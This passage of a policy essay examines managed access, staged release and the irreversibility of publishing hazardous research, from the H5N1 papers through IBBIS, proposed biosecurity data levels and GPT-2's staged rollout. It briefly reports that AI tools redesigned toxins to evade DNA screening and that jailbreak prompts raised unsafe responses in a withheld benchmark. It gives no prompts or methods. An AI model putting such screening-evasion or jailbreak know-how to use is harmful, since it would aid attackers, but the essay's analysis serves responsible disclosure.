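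The board had also considered how withholding the papers would affect international relations and pandemic preparations, but it did not explain how much weight it gave each factor. So it is hard to tell how much the members changed their minds about the danger or simply gave up on a restriction that nobody could carry out. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that a flawed review had led to flawed decisions, and NIH replied by letter.

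*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, after an independent assessment it had commissioned also favoured full publication. *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The affair led *Nature* to adopt its policy against restricting papers to selected readers, while it led the editors of *Science* to support an international system for findings too dangerous to publish openly.

### The Dutch export licence

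Dutch officials told Fouchier that under European export rules he needed a licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier believed his work was basic research. He at first said he would publish without a licence, but then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in late April 2012.

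By then Fouchier's first manuscript, which the American board had reviewed in October, had been in the United States for at least six months. Refusing the licence could still have stopped *Science* from receiving the revised version, but it could not bring the original back.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence for his paper. A Dutch district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In July 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether papers like his required a licence.

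An export licence is a poor substitute for managed access. Officials can refuse to let a manuscript leave the country, but once they approve it for a journal, they cannot control who reads it. They also lose most of their power after publication, because the rules exempt information in the public domain.

### Where US policy stands

While the board was reconsidering the H5N1 papers, the US government told its agencies to review the dual-use dangers of all the life-science research they funded. NIH found 785 projects on the listed pathogens and toxins and classed ten as research of concern, seven of which involved flu. If other precautions fell short, an agency could ask researchers to redact a paper voluntarily, or it could classify the research or stop funding it. The government did not set up the sharing system the board had wanted.

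President Trump's executive order of May 2025 shifted the emphasis towards stopping dangerous experiments. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain countries and called for suspending such research elsewhere until the government had a new policy. Officials had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules but took until July 2026 to issue the current funding ban. The ban should reduce the number of new papers that raise the H5N1 problem, but it does little about papers that are already public. A funding rule also has less effect on privately funded laboratories.

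A memo from EBRC (2026), a US research consortium for engineering biology, called for the federal government to build a managed-access system for sharing biological data. It argued that such a system could make data more secure and also more useful to researchers, because American biological data is scattered across databases that don't work well together.

### The data held by IBBIS

A non-profit organisation has since built a small version of what the board asked for in 2012. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, published a study in *Science* on the companies that make DNA to order and screen those orders for dangerous sequences. The team showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening missed them.

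The researchers spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies and others on a fix, and delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted it. But the repaired screening missed a small share of the redesigned proteins, so the study's data and code could still have helped an attacker.

In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, says that government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed about how much of the team's work to publish. Some wanted everything public so that others could check and extend the work, and some wanted more restraint. The team published the paper but gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which sorts it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

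A researcher who wants access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Anyone it approves signs an agreement tailored to the request, including a promise not to disclose the material, before receiving any data.

The scheme deals with several of the problems officials faced in 2012. IBBIS stores the files, the committee judges the applicants, and a contract sets out what readers may do. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. IBBIS can also release material when the danger has passed.

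But this was a much easier case than H5N1. The authors wanted the restriction, *Science* agreed to it, the main defenders already had the fix, and no country had supplied virus samples in return for a share of the results. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard, and he hopes other fields will copy it. He helped design the scheme, though, and his account mostly describes how it is meant to work.

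Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published figures on how many people have applied, how many the committee refused or how long decisions took. Such figures would show whether defenders can get what they need, but they would reveal less about security, because an approved reader could leak the files without anyone noticing. By the formula Conjecture used for its staff, if 40 approved readers each have a 99 percent chance of keeping the files safe, the chance that all of them do is 67 percent. A custodian can improve those odds by approving fewer people, but then more defenders will lack access.

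### Levels for biological data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) have proposed a much broader scheme for data that could train AI models in biology. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they sort such data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" by how much they expect it to help a model gain dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily.

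| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | People who use a managed-access service, which logs and limits their use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection | People whose identity the custodian has confirmed |
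| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a particular use, working in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | People who have passed screening beforehand, under the tightest controls |

At the top two levels, scientists would use a trusted research environment. They send their code to the computer that holds the data, and the custodian checks the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. An approved scientist can still remember or misuse a result, but has no copy of the dataset to leak. Training a large AI model this way would need far more computing power, and the custodian might have to keep the finished model inside the environment too,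 because people could use it to recover some of the data.

There is reasonably good evidence that withholding virus sequences from a model's training data makes it weaker on viruses. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, had a similar weakness after its developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms. But when some of the researchers behind the data levels trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting related sequences. Leaving data out of an open model gives limited protection if users can find the same data elsewhere and train the model on it.

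The levels would apply only to new data. In an interview for Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, Bloomfield describes the target as a small subset of data "that doesn’t yet exist". He and his colleagues aim to control the most worrying datasets before they become generally available to AI developers, which may be why they exempt older data. Developers already have copies of public sequences, and databases abroad hold them too, a difficulty *Seeking Security* raised in 2004. Exempting older data also avoids disrupting research that depends on it.

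This exemption is sensible, but it makes the scheme depend on new data being much more useful to an attacker than what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that it is, because a genetic sequence alone often does not reveal how a virus behaves in a living body, and they think measurements of that behaviour matter most. They also acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce, and that the levels would need revision if models could learn enough this way. Controls on new measurements would then be far less effective.

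### Who would run the system

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would assign a level to their data before collecting it, and an outside committee would check their decision. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself or delegate that review to a smaller group. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

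Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that managed access can be slow and unfair. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block unpopular research, and they can rarely appeal. Their proposed system would guarantee a reply within a fixed time and let researchers appeal to a neutral body. This matters for security as well as fairness, because defenders who give up on a slow committee go without the data, just as they would if it were secret.

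Speed matters most during an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic, is about the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That would help vaccine developers and other defenders, but the board could not expect to restore the restrictions after thousands of people had downloaded the data, so a single emergency could make a whole family of data permanently public.

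*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) makes a parallel proposal for AI tools, in which the checks on users would depend on how dangerous a tool is and what kind of access they want. A developer might not check users of the least dangerous tools at all, but might ask for project details and institutional supervision for the most dangerous. Developers would keep more control by running a tool as an online service than by releasing its weights.

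The same University of Virginia academic likes the proposal but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the academic says from experience that promotion committees took years to start giving credit for open software, and that most would not see a managed release as a comparable achievement. The laboratory would also have to pay to keep the service running. This is one person's experience, but the incentive is plausible, because a young scientist who restricts a model has to process applications and may lose the users and citations that open publication brings.

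### Before or after publication

The schemes differ in what they restrict, but nearly all of them depend on controlling it before it becomes public.

| Scheme | When the restriction would start | What was already out |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of the H5N1 papers | Before journal publication; the plan never took effect | Fouchier's conference talk |
| Dutch export licence | Before Fouchier sent his revised manuscript abroad | The talk, and an earlier manuscript in the United States |
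| IBBIS | Before the team released its sensitive data and code | A preprint about the work |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | Before scientists collect the data | Older data, which stays exempt |
| Tiers for AI tools (proposed) | When a developer first offers a tool | Any tool whose weights people have already downloaded |

Of these, only the IBBIS scheme is already handling requests for restricted research, and even there, some information came out first. Microsoft Research lists a preprint on the screening project from December 2024, ten months before the *Science* paper. The sensitive files still seem to have stayed out of circulation, so readers could learn that the screening had a weakness without receiving the tools to exploit it. The American board had wanted roughly the same division for H5N1.

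None of these cases shows a custodian successfully adding managed access to a work already published in full. An owner could still try it by withdrawing the public version and giving a copy to an organisation like IBBIS. This would reduce the loss to defenders by giving them a legitimate way to get the work, though it would not make the old copies harder to find. It would probably help most with a large dataset that few people had downloaded, or with later additions that nobody outside the group had seen.

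Researchers could also bypass the application process by using surviving copies. If the committee takes two months to reply and an old copy takes an evening to find, many honest researchers will use the old copy. The custodian will then know who applied but have little idea who else has the work.

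## How irreversibility enters the decision to release

Authors and custodians have the most control over research before anyone else has it, which is why nearly every scheme for managed access starts before publication. An author who expects a later restriction to achieve little should be more reluctant to release the work. But almost every publication is hard to undo and most do no harm, so irreversibility alone can't justify releasing nothing. How reluctant she should be depends largely on what she could learn by waiting.

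### Quasi-option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices in which one option is permanent and better information will arrive later. Suppose a landowner can build on wilderness this year or leave it alone. If she leaves it, she can still build next year, but if she builds and then learns that the wilderness was worth more, she can't restore it. Leaving the land alone therefore has some value beyond what she gets from it this year, because she can still act on what she learns. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

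Claude Henry independently published a similar result the same year. He showed that people choose the permanent option too often if they replace each uncertain quantity with its average and pick the option that then looks best. Even someone who is indifferent to risk should lean towards waiting, because the averages leave out the chance to respond to new information.

Withholding a paper is roughly like leaving land undeveloped, in that it keeps the option to go ahead later. But waiting is not fully reversible, since another group may publish first, and restricting a paper after publication may undo part of the harm. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to learn something relevant to the decision.

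### A worked decision

Take an invented case. A group has a result that would bring a benefit of 10 if it published now. There is a 10 percent chance that the result is dangerous, and then publication would also do harm of 200. Publishing now is worth

10 − (0.1 × 200) = −10.

Never publishing is worth 0, so if those were the only options the group should keep the result to itself.

It could also wait while outside experts review the paper. Waiting costs 2 of the benefit, which leaves 8. The review catches 80 percent of dangerous papers and raises no false alarms. Out of 100 such papers, 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The reviewers stop 8 of the dangerous ones and miss 2, so the group publishes 92 papers. Waiting is worth, per paper,

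(92 × 8 − 2 × 200) / 100 = 3.36.

All of that 3.36 is quasi-option value, because a group that waited and learned nothing would do best never to publish. But if the review caught fewer than 62.5 percent of the dangerous papers, the group would again do better to publish nothing.

Now suppose that a later restriction would avert a share *r* of any harm, without reducing the benefit. The values become

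publishing now = −10 + 20*r*

waiting = 3.36 + 4*r*.

As recall becomes more effective, the value of publishing now rises five times as fast, because five times as many dangerous papers would be in circulation. Publishing now is the better choice only when 16*r* is greater than 13.36, which means *r* must exceed 0.835. In the earlier illustrations of friction, recall was 68 percent effective when all readers were equally harmful and 20 percent effective when a determined few did most of the damage. Both fall short of this threshold, and popular works are probably even harder to recall.

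A recall of 68 percent could still mislead the group into publishing now. Doing so would be worth 3.6, which looks acceptable compared with never publishing, but waiting would be worth 6.08.

### What changes the answer

The result depends on the numbers, so it is worth varying them one at a time.

| Version of the case | Publishing now, no recall | Waiting, no recall | Recall above which publishing now wins |
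|---|---|---|---|
| As described | −10 | 3.36 | 83.5% |
| The review also blocks 20 percent of safe papers | −10 | 1.92 | 74.5% |
| Other groups publish half of the dangerous results anyway | −10 | −4.64 | 67% |
| The benefit is 30, and waiting costs 6 of it | 10 | 18.08 | 50.5% |

False alarms make waiting less attractive because they deprive the world of safe research. If recall were impossible and the reviewers blocked more than about 47 percent of safe papers, the group would do better never to publish.

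When other groups rediscover and publish half of the dangerous results anyway, waiting has a negative value but is still better than publishing now. Never publishing is also worth −10, because the group's silence prevents only half the harm. With no recall, publishing now becomes the best choice only if the chance of rediscovery exceeds 83.5 percent. This leaves out any benefit from the other group's version. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) lists rediscovery among the reasons people doubt that restriction works. It adds that a delay may still matter if it gives defenders time to prepare, which the example also leaves out.

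Larger benefits favour publishing sooner if the loss from waiting grows with them. If waiting still loses a fifth of the benefit, publishing now is the better choice once the benefit passes about 61, even if the work cannot be recalled. This might apply to a vaccine design during an epidemic.

The chance of danger probably matters most, and authors usually know least about it. If it were 1 percent instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 8 and waiting about 7.5. The two options are equal at about 1.3 percent. An organisation that put every paper through a slow review would therefore lose more than it gained on the great majority of them, and would do better with a quick check to pick out the few worth delaying.

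### When any one holder can publish

Rediscovery also means that several groups may hold the same result, and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such groups publish too often even if they all want what is best for everyone.

In their model, each of *N* groups estimates the value of publishing, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. A group publishes if its own estimate is positive. Suppose publication would really do harm, and each group has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. The probability that at least one publishes is

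1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true value of publication is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance *p* that any one group wrongly favors publication is about 16 percent. With four groups the chance of publication is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. This happens even if no group is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic one decides for all the others. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the winning bidder in an auction may similarly have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

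In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He guessed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Other physicists in Britain were soon making the same case, so one scientist's silence gave little protection. Bostrom and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they credit Rotblat with setting off the British bomb project.

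"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that when several people could each act alone, they should become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the greater chance that one of them acts on a mistaken judgment. They can also share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, or hold a majority vote and abide by it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

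Groups that can't talk to each other can still adjust their own standards by asking what publication would be worth if every other group had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, a group should publish only if its estimate of that value is above 0.54 when there are two groups, and above 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse afflicts any set of agents, including those who reason carefully. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational agents could manage it, but doubt that real people can do the calculations.

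A group that asks ten others whether to publish a hazardous method may have to tell them what the method is, and then ten more groups could leak it. The group can avoid this risk by imagining how the others would vote, but that relies on guesswork.

Consultation can also entrench secrecy. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well. But they concede that, on the historical record, their principle might not have done good overall. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession.

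The objection is strongest when the people with a vote share an interest in staying silent, as officials or employees of one company may. It is much weaker among rival scientists, who get credit for publishing first and so have a reason to underrate the danger.

The unilateralist's curse can also keep too much research private. When any member of a group can block a release, the most pessimistic member decides, so Conjecture's rule that every member of a project must agree to its release would tend to have this effect. After publication, the curse makes recall harder, because the holder who worries least can keep the work available.

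### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was an early attempt to use a delay to learn. The company built the model in four sizes and released the smallest first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the stages in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

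| Month in 2019 | Size of the model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing the work |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of a report on the model's effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI monitored forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment. It found some discussion of misusing the model but no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of the first release had prompted it, so announcing that the model was too dangerous to release in full may have given some people the idea of misusing it. The company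 acknowledged that it could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to monitor.

Four outside institutions got early access to study the larger models. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter model as credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger models the figure was about 75 percent, close to that for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355- and 774-million ones. In the autumn, this suggested that releasing the largest model would add little to what people could already do with the 774-million one.

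OpenAI's simple detector could distinguish the smallest GPT-2 model's text from human writing 88 percent of the time, but the rate fell to 74 percent for the largest. By November a better detector reached about 95 percent. But a centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that this made its output much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

Meanwhile, other people were building the same thing. In June Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich and later Conjecture's chief executive, announced that he had replicated the largest model and would release it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used free computing from Google that he valued at $43,000. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based partly on interviews, reports that Leahy thought OpenAI's published code was "basically 80%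 of what you need". The secrecy had also made the project more appealing to him.

OpenAI's staff spoke to Leahy within a day or so and gave him more detail on how people might misuse the model, but he still meant to release it. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous and would need a habit of respecting each other's caution. Leahy did not want to be the famous case of someone breaking that habit.

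*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects Leahy's explanations, praises him for avoiding the unilateralist's curse. He stated his plan and asked for objections before acting, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But this was an easy test, because his copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had already released, so withholding it kept almost nothing from anyone.

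In August two master's students at Brown University released a working version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 and stressed that the students had no earlier experience with language models. They argued that if so many people could replicate the model, delaying its release protected nobody, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text. They had written to GPT-2's developers with technical questions and received no reply. OpenAI had spoken to the student who made a poor copy, without persuading him, but missed its chance to talk to the Brown students. In September Salesforce published a slightly larger model, also without contacting OpenAI's policy team.

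After August, delaying the release further offered little protection. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release in November. In its report, OpenAI gave more weight to the rarity of misuse and the benefits it had seen, but it also recognised that motivated people could replicate the model whatever the company did.

The effect of the nine-month delay is hard to judge. Little misuse appeared, which could mean that the delay helped or that it was unnecessary. The second seems more likely, given how little anyone did with the models already released. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, since it gave OpenAI a chance to discover a danger, and OpenAI couldn't know beforehand that it would find so little. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a comparable model at around $20. Withholding such a model can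 delay other people's access only briefly.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI on publication norms, lists several other ways to arrange a delay. Authors can announce a release date in advance, which stops a temporary delay from becoming permanent. They can also wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same result, or set a date to reconsider. A fixed release date makes sense when defenders know how long a fix will take, and a review date makes sense when nobody knows.

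### Publication review in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now review much of their research before publishing it, but danger is only one of the reasons. In a 2019 statement that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, Google said it generally tried to share its research but first reviewed the potential for abuse, considering how the benefits compared with the harms, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the risk.

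By 2025 Google DeepMind was also reviewing papers for commercial reasons. That April the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former staff and reported that publishing had become harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the laboratory had held back work that showed Google's models doing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

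DeepMind's response is harder to find. *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the report on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, says the company replied that early guidance saves researchers wasted effort and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts may be right, because a laboratory can publish many papers and still withhold the ones that matter most to its rivals. An embargo of this kind might slow the spread of a dangerous technique by accident. But if nobody examines the danger during those six months, the public suffers the drawbacks of waiting without gaining the quasi-option value.

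Anthropic has described an approach closer to the worked example. The company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal infohazard review. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the procedure or said how often it withholds something, so outsiders can't judge how many safe papers it blocks or how many dangerous ones it catches.

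MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has explained its reasoning in much more detail. Its jailbreak benchmark tests how well AI models resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prompts raised the share of unsafe responses from about 11 to 19 percent in tests of eight open-weight models. Publishing the prompts would have let other researchers check this result, but also given attackers a set of prompts that work.

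The team treated every disclosure as irreversible because "published results cannot be recalled". It published overall grades for each model, the scoring rules and the error rates of its automatic judges. It withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks. Approved auditors and researchers can see these under controlled conditions. The team also withheld each model's results on particular hazards, such as weapons of mass destruction, because it thought such sensitive figures should come with margins of error, which it could not yet measure properly.

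The team plans to release some of those results once it can supply the margins. Child-safety experts advised that figures for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that fight it, so the team expects to publish them. For weapons of mass destruction, the team expects never to publish more than results pooled across all the models. This is a good example of treating a delay as temporary when more information could change the decision.

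Maple and colleagues judged each item by its worst realistic harm, a stricter standard than the calculation in the worked example. This standard risks neglecting how likely the harm is, which the judge in the *Progressive* case never estimated. The team partly guarded against this by asking whether attackers lacked information or materials, and how skilled the likely attackers were. The team also had a reason for secrecy unrelated to danger, since developers can train their models to pass a test whose questions are public.

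### Models that a developer can switch off

The calculation changes if the developer keeps control of what it releases. Suppose that suspending a hosted model would avert 90 percent of the harm in the worked example. Releasing it now would then be worth 8, and waiting would be worth 6.96. If the developer released open weights instead, and recalling them would avert only 10 percent of the harm, releasing now would be worth −8 and waiting would be worth 3.76. It could therefore be reasonable to offer the model as a service today but not as a download.

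Developers have used this control. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, a hosted model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Everyone else could still use the model for ordinary work, so they lost much less than if OpenAI had withheld it entirely.

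A hosted release also lets the developer learn about misuse by watching for it instead of trying to imagine it, while people benefit from the model. But 90 percent recall assumes that the developer notices the misuse early. If a user needs only one answer to do serious harm, suspending the model the next day does not take that answer back, so for the worst dangers a hosted model may need as much review before release as an open one.

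A developer that hosts a model before releasing its weights has to keep the weights secure in the meantime. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which cut short the time in which the company could have learned from the hosted service. Releasing the weights is also a second decision, and it is much harder to reverse than the decision to host the model.

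### What holding back costs

In the worked example, waiting reduced the benefit from 10 to 8. If waiting reduced it by more than about 5.65, and recall were impossible, the group would do better never to publish. Real losses from waiting are hard to put on that scale, and the people who decide often don't bear them.

Restricting access to a model can slow work on safety. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, told Shevlane that he tried to avoid this by giving the model's weights to researchers who emailed him, after little more than a web search for their names. This was quick and easy for defenders, but any patient impostor could have got through. OpenAI's agreements with its four partners were more secure, but they took long negotiations and required the partners to submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI suggested vetting researchers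 once for access to several models.

Withholding also leads people to repeat each other's work. Leahy and the Brown students between them used about $93,000 worth of computing, by their own estimates, to rebuild something OpenAI already had. The waste could be far greater with today's largest models, although fewer people could afford to replicate them. Groups that keep their results private can't easily tell whether doing so protects anything. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether other laboratories were close to a similar model, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how the replications were going.

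A company that withholds research may find it harder to keep its researchers. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI staff move, think DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have weakened its appeal. In the previous 12 months, 25 percent of the people leaving DeepMind had gone to Anthropic. The timing fits that explanation, but higher pay or a preference for another company's work could also explain the moves, and Anthropic withholds research too.

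Outsiders lose some ability to check what a developer says about its own models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and published a six-page summary of its safety three weeks later. British lawmakers complained that the summary gave no substantive detail about outside tests, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Publishing safety results late does not delay the danger from a model that is already public.

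The Partnership on AI warns that companies can also present a commercial decision as a responsible one. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that less openness would concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and countries. They think institutions with clear rules for publication decisions could reduce that risk. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors could then report bad results without fearing that the developer would deny them access to the next model.
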